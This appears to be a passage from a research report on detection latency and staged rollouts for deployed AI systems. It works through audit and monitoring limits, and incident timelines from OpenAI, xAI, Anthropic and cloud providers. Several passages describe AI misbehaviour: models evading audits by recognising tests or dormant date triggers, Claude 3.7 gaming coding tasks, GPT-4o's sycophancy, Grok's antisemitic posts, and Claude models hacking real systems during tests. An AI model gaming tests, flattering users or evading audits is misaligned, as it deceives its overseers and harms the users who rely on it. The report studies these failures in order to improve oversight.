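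If the condition holds and the training objective is good, a developer does not have to foresee every situation. The model may do badly when circumstances change, but retraining on the new data corrects it, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. Mathematicians can prove regret limits of this kind for some simple learning problems in which the error function is convex (bowl-shaped). Neural networks have no such guarantee, though Christiano thought it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from them.

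A developer's delays are measured in hours, but k counts decisions, so k grows with the fleet. A fleet that takes 1 million actions an hour and needs two days for retraining has a k of 48 million. If each action can lose at most one dollar, ρk is $48 million. With the same model and retraining time, a fleet ten times larger has a ρk of $480 million. To reduce that to $48 million, the developer would have to retrain ten times faster, limit the loss per action to ten cents or cap the number of actions.

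These worst-case figures assume that every action goes as wrong as it can. If only 1 percent of the smaller fleet's actions are bad, it loses at most $480,000 in the two days. A developer who can halt the fleet before retraining it limits the damage further, because only the decisions made before the halt count. When instances start failing at the same time, the actual loss is closer to the worst case, because far more of the k decisions can go wrong together.

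It can also raise ρ. A mistaken withdrawal of $1,000 does a bank little harm on an ordinary day, but after 10,000 others like it, the same withdrawal may make the bank fail. The limit on the harm from a single decision has to hold in whatever state the earlier decisions have created. A developer who assesses each action as if the rest of the fleet were behaving normally may greatly underestimate ρ.

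Buhl and colleagues show how much a developer may have to restrict a system to make the condition plausible. They consider an AI agent that does research for its own developer inside a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and hands over something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the datacentre. Training continues throughout, and the developer must update the model often enough and be able to update all its copies effectively. They cautiously assume that any remaining errors could form a coordinated plan, so safety requires the system to make fewer errors than such a plan would need. They accept that the argument does not hold where even a few errors can do great harm.

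A single irreversible act that does unacceptable harm breaks the low-stakes condition at any latency. Even if the developer could retrain after every decision, k would be 1 and ρk would equal ρ, which is already too much. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion about fleets of financial agents. Where harm is reversible, they require detection and reaction together to take less time than the system takes to leave its safe range. They also prove that no policy of monitoring and intervention during operation changes the probability of an irreversible disaster. The proof assumes that such intervention cannot intercept the irreversible act, so it applies to alarms that sound afterwards but not to checks that hold an action until someone approves it.

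Satisfying the condition does not guarantee a good outcome either. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage if people did not understand what the pieces added up to. In change-detection terms, the reviewers would see every action but learn nothing from it, so the quantity *I* would be zero. Retraining would not help, because it would reward the same actions again. Christiano considered the low-stakes setting one part of the alignment problem, worth solving on its own, and catastrophes the other part.

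### Catastrophes that must not happen even once

Christiano had proposed a model for that other part in 2016, under the name "learning with catastrophes". He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In the model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, and each produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, the developer can show any transcript, including an invented one, to an "oracle", such as a human quality analyst, who judges whether it is catastrophic. Once the agent acts in the real world, there is no time to consult the oracle, and one catastrophic transcript counts as failure. The developer wants a low probability of failure and, if none occurs, as much reward as possible. The model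 does not include detection latency, because all detection has to happen before the agent acts in the real world.

With unlimited computing power, the developer could run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode, add any catastrophe to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until none remained. Since nobody can search every environment, Christiano suggested training a second system, an adversary, to look for environments in which the agent fails. The agent goes on to a real episode only after the adversary has failed to find one a set number of times in a row. The hope is that if a capable adversary cannot provoke a catastrophe, the real world will not either.

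Christiano saw serious problems with this and did not think it would work on its own. The adversary can miss a trigger that later occurs in the real world. The oracle may also fail, since a powerful system could do something disastrous that looks harmless to a human judge. For such systems, Christiano wanted humans and AI to judge together, as a team more competent than the system in training. Finally, the model requires that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe in every situation, which may not be true of every task. Still, the approach suits harm that nobody can reverse, because only computing time is lost when the adversary finds a catastrophe in a simulation.

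### The case for catching and correcting

Developers cannot currently prove that a model is free of dangerous dispositions, but they release models anyway. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on its Alignment Science blog, argues for catching and correcting misalignment, meaning dispositions at odds with what the developer intended. Under this approach, the developer audits a model during training with many largely independent methods, including examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the approximate cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Once the model passes, the developer releases it, keeps monitoring it, and restarts the process if a serious warning sign appears in use.

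The approach can use existing methods and does not require a theory of why models become misaligned, which the essay describes as out of reach in the short term. In an Anthropic trial, several independent methods revealed important facts about a model that ordinary behavioural testing did not readily show. During the development of Claude 3.7, evaluations found that the model was gaming its coding tasks, and changes to its training partly fixed the problem. Monitoring after release is also powerful for faults that appear at scattered times and do repairable harm. In the bell-curve fleet with a 10-day spread, stopping the fleet after two failures can protect nearly 10,000 other instances.

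The plan rests on the premise that if a model is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could reveal this before the harm occurs, perhaps but not necessarily before release. If an audit finds the flaw before release, onset spread, fleet size and response delay don't matter. If discovery depends on monitoring the model in use, the technique must reveal the flaw early enough for the developer to stop the fleet before the harm occurs. The premise that a technique could reveal the flaw doesn't guarantee that it will do so in time. Warning signs are often ambiguous, as Anthropic admits, and each hour that experts spend debating one adds to the fixed delay.

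The methods must also not all miss the same flaw. Six audits that each miss a tenth of misaligned models would together miss only one in a million if their misses were independent. But they would together miss at least one in a hundred if that share of misaligned models could evade all six for a common reason, such as recognising tests. The essay does not assume complete independence. It recommends that researchers who know all the methods try to build a misaligned model that passes them, but notes that failing to build one is only indirect evidence of safety.

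Another premise is that the corrections remove flaws instead of hiding them. Each time a developer rejects a model and tries again, a misaligned model has another chance to pass the audits. If every attempt produced a misaligned model and the audits missed one in 1,000, the chance of at least one passing would be about 1 percent over ten attempts and about 63 percent over 1,000. If the audits missed only one in a million, the risk over 1,000 attempts would be 0.1 percent. Anthropic's essay similarly suggests that thousands of rounds might be safe with excellent and varied methods, but that a handful could lead to failure with only two or three methods. It limits the plan to systems of roughly human-expert ability, because much more capable ones might find ways around the audits that no human tester would think of.

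The essay also lists findings that would cast doubt on the audits. One is a sign that a model responds to the date or other features of its situation that testers cannot convincingly fake. A fault triggered by such a feature could stay dormant through every audit and appear only after release, across the whole fleet at once.

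## How quickly developers have noticed faults in deployed models

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to show how long the steps between the start and end of a fault took. In nine cases from 2025 and 2026, the faults lasted between 16 hours and eleven months. In most cases, the developer took longer to notice the fault, or to agree that there was one, than to stop it.

### Loud and silent failures

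Ordinary monitoring software detects some faults within minutes and others never. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) call a failure loud if it produces a signal that such software already checks for, such as an error code, a crash or a timeout. In a silent failure, the system returns a reply with the standard HTTP success code, but the content is wrong.

Pandey and Singh found one visible fault and one silent fault while stress-testing a gateway, which is software that passes requests from applications to several companies' models. When one provider briefly failed, all 100 test agents retried at the same fixed intervals and overloaded it each time, so a quarter of the requests failed permanently. Any error counter would have recorded these failures. The silent fault occurred when two processes handling the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and saved the result,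 and the later save erased the earlier one. The model then answered from a history with a turn missing, but every request counted as a success. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they happened to be measuring how consistently the model kept to its persona.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that no alert fired and somebody found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures, five days for unannounced drift in a model's behaviour and 30 days when the evaluation system was itself at fault. These figures are rough, because each of these three classes contains only four or five incidents and Bajaj alone judged how people had detected them. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was ordinary accounting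 software. The ranking is still plausible, and it suggests that faults in a model's dispositions will be slow to detect, since a flattering or misleading reply arrives on time and without an error code.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

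- On Thursday 24 April the rollout began, and by Friday it was complete.
- Over the next two days staff watched early usage and feedback.
- By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm.
- On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because engineers had to keep the service stable while they did it.

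Developers took about three days from the start of the rollout to detect the fault, and almost two more to stop it completely. The onset was simultaneous because the rollout took only about a day, so the whole fleet had the fault well before anyone detected it.

OpenAI reversed the update before it fully understood the fault, and it was still looking for the explanation after the old version was back.

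Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that informed the launch decision tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

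A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the new version without revealing what was wrong with it. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI had also added such ratings to the model's training as a new reward, which it believes helped cause the problem. Training had therefore pushed the model towards behaviour that the test counted as success.

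### Grok's posts on X

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler in replies to users of the social network X. In an apology a few days later, xAI blamed a change to the code around the model, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, that had restored old instructions. These included telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X shortly after 3 p.m., after the old instructions had been active for 16 hours.

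These failures did not show up in error counts either. People noticed them quickly because the posts were public and outrageous. Most chatbot replies are read in private by one person, who may not know that anything is wrong. xAI could also stop the harm by turning off a single feature, whereas OpenAI kept its chatbot running while it changed versions. Even with both advantages, the fault lasted through a night and most of a working day.

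### Faults that looked like normal variation

Anthropic's customers waited longer in the late summer of 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run the Claude models. The bugs gave users worse answers, although the models' weights were sound.

The longest-lasting bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected more than others.

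On 25 August a faulty setting began to corrupt some output. A user might find a Thai word in the answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in code. At about the same time (Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August), a change to the way the models pick each word exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely next word from consideration. A workaround had hidden it since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

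Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month, because the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Suppose, hypothetically, that users complain about 1 percent of correctly routed answers and 5 percent of misrouted ones. The overall complaint rate rises from 1 percent to 1.03 percent when 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, and to 1.64 percent when 16 percent are. With one false alarm per billion answers, the formula ln(γ) ÷ I implies that a detector needs about 12,000 answers to detect the larger rise and about 4 million to detect the smaller one.

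Four million answers is not a lot for a company with millions of users. But the formula assumes that the complaint rate before the change was steady and known. If the rate varies by 10 percent from week to week for unrelated reasons, more data alone won't separate a 3 percent rise from that variation. Comparing misrouted requests with others made on the same day would work much better, but engineers would have to know which requests were misrouted.

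Anthropic's evaluations also missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its usual practice of releasing changes to small canary groups first did not catch the damage either. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations unless users reported them. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so it was hard to identify a single cause from the complaints. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

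Anthropic rolled back the corrupting setting on 2 September and deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, though the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. Anthropic needed two attempts to fix the compiler bug. A notice quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) listed the bug as resolved after it had affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers found on 12 September that it also affected Opus 3. A developer can declare a fault resolved too early if it has not identified every affected model.

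Afterwards Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on its production systems. Half a year later it had much the same problem with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again traces a confusing mix of complaints to three separate changes that were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Anthropic made one of the changes deliberately. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Internal tests suggested a slight loss of quality. Users soon began to say that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find and change, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The evidence came early and the cause was known, so most of the 34 days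 went on deciding whether the change was a fault.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. The program was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing it at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

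The third change, on 16 April, told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problems with it. By then, engineers were responding to the complaints by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic stopped this fault faster than its other five because people were already looking for a problem.

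AI may shorten some of these searches. When Anthropic later asked its models to review the code changes behind the forgetting bug, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug if it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Gaps that lasted for months

Users are less likely to complain about a safeguard that has stopped working than about a tool that gets worse, because nothing has gone wrong from their side. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In May 2025, the company had begun to release models with classifiers, separate programs meant to block help with making biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced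 around 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day.

The gap could last eleven months because an answer that should have been blocked looks like any other answer. Sampling more ordinary conversations would have been a slow way to find it, since few of them contain anything to block. A single test request that the classifiers should block, sent through the contractors' platform, could have exposed the gap on the first day.

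Developers can overlook a failure for months even when their logs contain plain evidence of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. In August, while preparing material for outside reviewers, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth case, which had been on record since January, about seven months earlier.

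Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure the search's sensitivity well. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding all four. At 95 percent confidence, the result shows only that the search catches more than about 47 percent of such incidents, assuming that any unknown ones resemble the known ones.

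### Monitoring of agents inside AI companies

AI companies run many agents on their own code and computers, where mistakes can do a lot of damage and privacy is less of an obstacle to monitoring. OpenAI said in March 2026 that an automated monitor reviewed its internal coding agents' work within 30 minutes of completion, much faster than the days or weeks that customers' complaints took to have an effect. However, the 30 minutes don't include the time the agent spends working, and the figure applies only to misconduct that the monitor can detect.

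Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring an agent's actions afterward from blocking them beforehand. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, monitoring covers about half of the text processed by Anthropic's agent software, and people review about 50 trajectories (records of one agent's steps through a task) a week. If staff chose those 50 at random and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put the share of bad trajectories below about 6 percent. A year of such samples would lower that bound to about 1 in 870. Human review on this scale can check whether the automated monitor is working but cannot replace it.

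Outsiders have had limited opportunities to test such systems. In a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, METR followed it with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and to a lesser degree because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence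 suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Still, they had seen more than the public had and were less impressed. Estimates of detection latency based on what companies publish are probably too low.

### Reporting deadlines

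Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities after becoming aware of it, ten days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules can help regulators investigate and warn other companies. They do little to shorten the delays described here, because the deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that takes seven months to find one can still report it on time.

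### Total delays

Each delay in the table runs from when users were first exposed to the fault until the fault ended. The typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests, because the table can include only faults that somebody found and a company chose to disclose.

| Fault | Onset | Alarm | Stop | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts on X | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. | Morning of 8 July | 8 July, after 3 p.m. | 16 hours |
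| Claude Code: word limit | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | 5 days |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude: compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not stated | 10 April | 15 days |
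| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon after | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Late August | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform | 30 to 44 days |
| Claude: missing bioweapon classifiers | May 2025 | By April 2026 | April 2026 | 11 months |

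## Staged rollouts, canaries and the faults that pass through them

The damage a fault does depends on how long it lasts and how much of the fleet has it. A developer who takes days to notice a fault can still limit the damage by releasing each change to a small part of the fleet first. This works well for faults that show up soon and often. It does not help when a change bypasses the staged rollout, or when the fault's trigger occurs only after the whole fleet has the change.

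### How a canary works

Miners once took canaries underground because poisonous gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. In software, the canary is the small part of a fleet that receives a change first. The procedure, which Google's *Canarying Releases* describes in detail, goes as follows:

1. The developer gives the new version to a small part of the fleet, ideally a random one. The rest of the fleet, or a sample of it, keeps the old version and serves as the control group.
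2. Both groups serve real users over the same period.
3. Monitoring software records the same measurements for each group, such as the share of requests that fail.
4. A statistical test checks whether the canary is doing meaningfully worse than the control group.
5. If it is, the developer puts the canary back on the old version. If not, a larger part of the fleet receives the new version and the comparison starts again, until the whole fleet has it.

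Operators have to measure the new and old versions separately. In Google's example, a new version handles 5 percent of the traffic and fails 20 percent of its requests. The failure rate for the whole service is then only 1 percent, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise, but comparing the two versions makes the fault obvious.

Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe the program that does the fourth step at Google, where it evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It needs at least five minutes of data and returns only a pass or a fail. They point out that a canary has an advantage over ordinary monitoring because the engineers know exactly when and where the change happened and have a control group. The control group goes through the same weekends and holidays as the canary, so much of the normal variation cancels out. However, because the program learns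 which differences are typical of a system, engineers who keep retrying a bad release can teach it to accept the fault.

A canary reduces harm even though it slows detection. Suppose a new version of a model has a fault that makes each instance fail, on average, once per 1,000 hours of running. The fleet has 100,000 instances, the developer recognises the fault after five failures, and going back to the old version takes two hours. If the whole fleet gets the new version at once, the fifth failure comes after three minutes, and another 200 follow before the old version is restored. If only 1 percent of the fleet gets it, the fifth failure comes after five hours, and two more follow. Detection takes 100 times longer, but the total falls from 205 failures to seven.

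### Size, duration and metrics

A larger canary produces evidence faster but exposes more users. A longer one covers more kinds of use but delays the next release. A company that releases software every day cannot run each canary for a week without overlapping them, which Google advises against because their effects could mix. A canary that runs at three in the morning will also miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

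The canary also has to last at least as long as one unit of work. Google makes this point about slow jobs such as video encoding, and it applies equally to AI agents. If an agent's typical task takes two days, a one-day canary will end before most tasks started during it have produced a result.

Google suggests using no more than about a dozen metrics, the ones that best reflect problems users would notice. If the limits are too strict, sound releases fail and engineers start to ignore the results, but limits that are too loose let bad releases pass. One compromise is to match the metrics to the stage. Engineers check the tiny first stage only for unmistakable trouble such as crashes, and use subtler measurements in later stages, which have enough data for them.

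The comparison can also mislead because the canary and control groups are rarely separate. They may share databases and networks, and a user may include a reply from the canary in their next request, which goes to the control group. A bad canary can therefore damage the control group, and if both get worse together, the difference between them may stay small. For this reason Google also recommends checking the service against absolute standards. AI agents are especially likely to affect each other in this way, because one agent's code, emails and notes become another's input.

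### Why sequential tests replaced fixed-sample ones

Older canary systems used statistical tests designed to be run once, on a sample of fixed size. Running the test early can miss a small fault, but waiting exposes users to any large fault for longer. Checking repeatedly, as engineers are tempted to do, increases the chance of mistaking random variation for a fault.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran fixed-sample tests as data arrived. To measure the effect on false alarms, the researchers simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions. They ran each test, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent, after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two fixed-sample tests raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the 100 comparisons, while the sequential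 test that Netflix adopted raised none.

The sequential test draws a band around the measured distribution for each version. Each band is wide enough that, with high probability, the true distribution stays inside it at every sample size, so engineers can check the results as often as they like. The bands narrow as data come in, and the test raises an alarm when they separate at any point. A sequential band is less precise than a fixed-sample band. By Lindon and colleagues' formulas, it needs about 4,000 observations to become as narrow as a fixed-sample band with 1,000.

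The test detects large faults almost immediately. In one Netflix canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, videos took slightly longer to start, and the test detected the delay in 65 seconds. The previous method would have needed at least half an hour in each case.

The test compares whole distributions because an average can hide a fault. If most viewers wait a little less and a few wait far longer, the average delay may not change. Netflix also needs a rule for ending a canary when no fault appears, so the test passes a version once any remaining difference is probably smaller than a tolerance chosen by the developer. A fault that affects one user in a million will fall below any practical tolerance.

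### The chance that a canary shows a fault

A canary can find rarer faults the more instance-hours it runs. Suppose a fault's trigger occurs randomly and independently in each instance, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per instance-hour. A canary that runs on a fraction c of a fleet of N instances for W hours accumulates cNW instance-hours, so the trigger occurs λcNW times on average.

The audit formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies here. Divide the instance-hours into n equal slices, so short that the trigger hardly ever occurs twice in one. Each slice contains the trigger with probability p = λcNW/n, and as n grows, the chance that the canary shows the fault approaches

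1 − exp(−λcNW)

For a fleet of 100,000 instances, a 1 percent canary that runs for 24 hours accumulates 24,000 instance-hours.

| The fault strikes once per | Average failures in the canary | Chance that the canary shows it | Average time between failures in the full fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 instance-hours | 24 | Almost 100% | 36 seconds |
| 100,000 instance-hours | 0.24 | 21% | 1 hour |
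| 1 million instance-hours | 0.024 | 2.4% | 10 hours |
| 100 million instance-hours | 0.00024 | 0.024% | 6 weeks |

The canary will almost certainly reveal the most common of these faults. It will probably miss the one-in-a-million fault, which would then occur about every ten hours across the full fleet. The developer would have to run the 1 percent canary for 125 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that fault.

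Later stages are more likely to expose a fault because they involve more instances. If the developer follows the first day with a day at 10 percent and a day at 50 percent, the three days total about 1.46 million instance-hours, and the chance of seeing the one-in-a-million fault rises to 77 percent. Most of that chance comes from the third day, when half the fleet already has the new version.

Missing such a rare fault is often tolerable if no single failure is catastrophic, because the failures happen hours apart and ordinary monitoring has time to catch the fault after the rollout. A canary is therefore most useful against common faults, which would do a great deal of harm before a full release could be reversed.

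As in an audit, only failures that the metrics register count towards λ. In OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o, users partly rewarded the fault in their ratings. The canary must also resemble the fleet. Many companies try new versions on their own staff first, where a fault that appears only in Hindi, or only in hospital paperwork, may never come up.

### When one trigger reaches every instance

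The formula fails when one event reaches all instances together, because they then provide only a single trial between them, like the agents in the trading-suspension example. For an event that occurs at random at a rate of μ (mu) per hour, the chance that it falls within the canary's run is

1 − exp(−μW)

This formula does not include the size of the fleet or the canary's share of it. An event that occurs once every 100 days on average, such as the failure of a data service that every instance uses, has about a 1 percent chance of happening during a 24-hour canary. A developer who mistakenly applied the earlier formula would set λ at 1 per 2,400 hours and multiply by 24,000 instance-hours to get ten expected failures. They would then conclude that the canary was 99.995 percent certain to show the fault.

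Enlarging the canary would not help. Running it longer would, but it would take about 300 days to have a 95 percent chance of meeting the event. If the event comes during the canary, staging limits the failure to 1 percent of the fleet, because the other 99 percent still has the old version. If it comes after the rollout is complete, the whole fleet fails. When the date of the event is known, chance plays little part, and detection depends on whether the canary runs on that date.

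### A change that skipped the stages: CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Machines that came online after that were safe. Those that had already crashed were harder to repair, and it took until about 29 July for 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to be online again.

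CrowdStrike installs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer to look for attacks. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to volunteers and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The file that caused the crash was part of the "Rapid Response Content", which defines the suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for and which CrowdStrike sent to all customers at once.

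CrowdStrike had reasons for this. Attackers change their methods quickly, and customers remain exposed until the new instructions arrive. The files contained data, not program code, so they seemed less dangerous. A program called the Content Validator checked each file before release. Four earlier sets of instructions of the same type had worked without trouble since March.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why those four successes did not reveal the fault. The definition of this type of instruction listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. All the earlier instructions accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the July instructions required a particular value. To check it, the sensor read memory past the end of its list of inputs, which crashed Windows. The Content Validator had approved the file because it was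 written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 inputs.

The fault had been in the sensor since February and went undetected through a staged release and four updates. But the July file would have failed even a very short canary, because it crashed a computer the next time Windows sent the sensor a message of the relevant kind. A trial of a few minutes on one machine in 1,000 would have crashed several thousand computers instead of several million. Running the file on a single test machine with a real sensor would probably have revealed the fault. The need for speed is a good reason not to spend a week on staging, but a weak reason to skip a five-minute trial. CrowdStrike has since begun to test every new set of instructions and release it gradually, with a waiting period at each stage.

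### A fault that slept through the stages: Google Cloud

Google used a staged rollout for the code that brought down much of its cloud service on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), an incident page by an affected customer, reproduces Google's report in full. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each incoming request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. No region had a policy that used the new check, so the faulty code never ran during the rollout. Each region therefore looked healthy, and Google moved on to the next.

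Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a new policy entry with some fields left blank went into the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the entry to every region within seconds. Service Control tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again, in every region at once.

Google's response was very fast:

- Within 2 minutes, engineers were working on the incident.
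- Within 10 minutes, they had found the cause.
- After about 25 minutes, they were ready to turn off the faulty check, using a switch that the developers had built into the release.
- Within 40 minutes, the switch had taken effect everywhere.

Recovery took longer, especially in the largest regions, where so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on. The region us-central1 needed up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. In a preliminary report, Google (2025) said that the whole incident lasted three hours and that the other regions recovered after about two. The incident affected dozens of products, including Gmail, and one of them, AppSheet, did not return to normal until 4 p.m.

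Better detection could have saved two minutes at most. The outage also disabled some of the tools for detecting it. Google's public status page ran on the failed infrastructure and showed no notice for about an hour, and some customers lost their own monitoring because they ran it on Google Cloud.

Google's report says that a feature flag, a setting that turns on new code gradually after it is installed, would have prevented the outage. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) asks how Google can know this, given that the code ran in production for two weeks without failing. The doubt is reasonable, because if engineers had turned the flag on region by region before 12 June, while no policy used the new check, every region would still have looked healthy. The flag would have helped only if turning it on had prompted somebody to test a policy that used the check,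 or if the blank entry had arrived while the check was still off in some regions.

Google's other remedy, copying such data to one region at a time, deals with the problem more directly because it would have confined the crash to the first region, whatever the fault in the code. Hochstein points out that it may bring new problems, since regions will have different quotas for the same customer while a change is spreading.

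In both the CrowdStrike and Google failures, code containing a dormant fault went out slowly and carefully, but the data that triggered it went out fast. A staged rollout tests code only with the data that exist at the time.

### A fault set off by the calendar: Azure

On 29 February 2012, Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure, failed because of a leap-day bug. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) traces the failure to a small program in each virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents. When a virtual machine first started, this program created a security certificate valid for one year. It calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year, which on leap day gave 29 February 2013. That date does not exist, so the program failed.

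The trigger arrived everywhere at midnight UTC, but the failures did not all come at once, because only new virtual machines needed certificates and those already running had theirs. The fault spread fastest in clusters of servers where Microsoft was installing an update, because the update kept starting new machines. It also spread through automatic recovery. After three failed attempts to start a virtual machine, the system treated the server as broken and moved its virtual machines to healthy servers, where the same thing happened.

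Each attempt took 25 minutes to time out, so the first serious alarm came after 75 minutes. It automatically stopped the updates and alerted staff while the fault was still spreading slowly through other clusters. Most applications that used several virtual machines stayed available, though with less capacity, because the fault did not affect all the machines at once. If the same mistake had shut down running machines at midnight, they would all have failed 75 minutes before the alarm.

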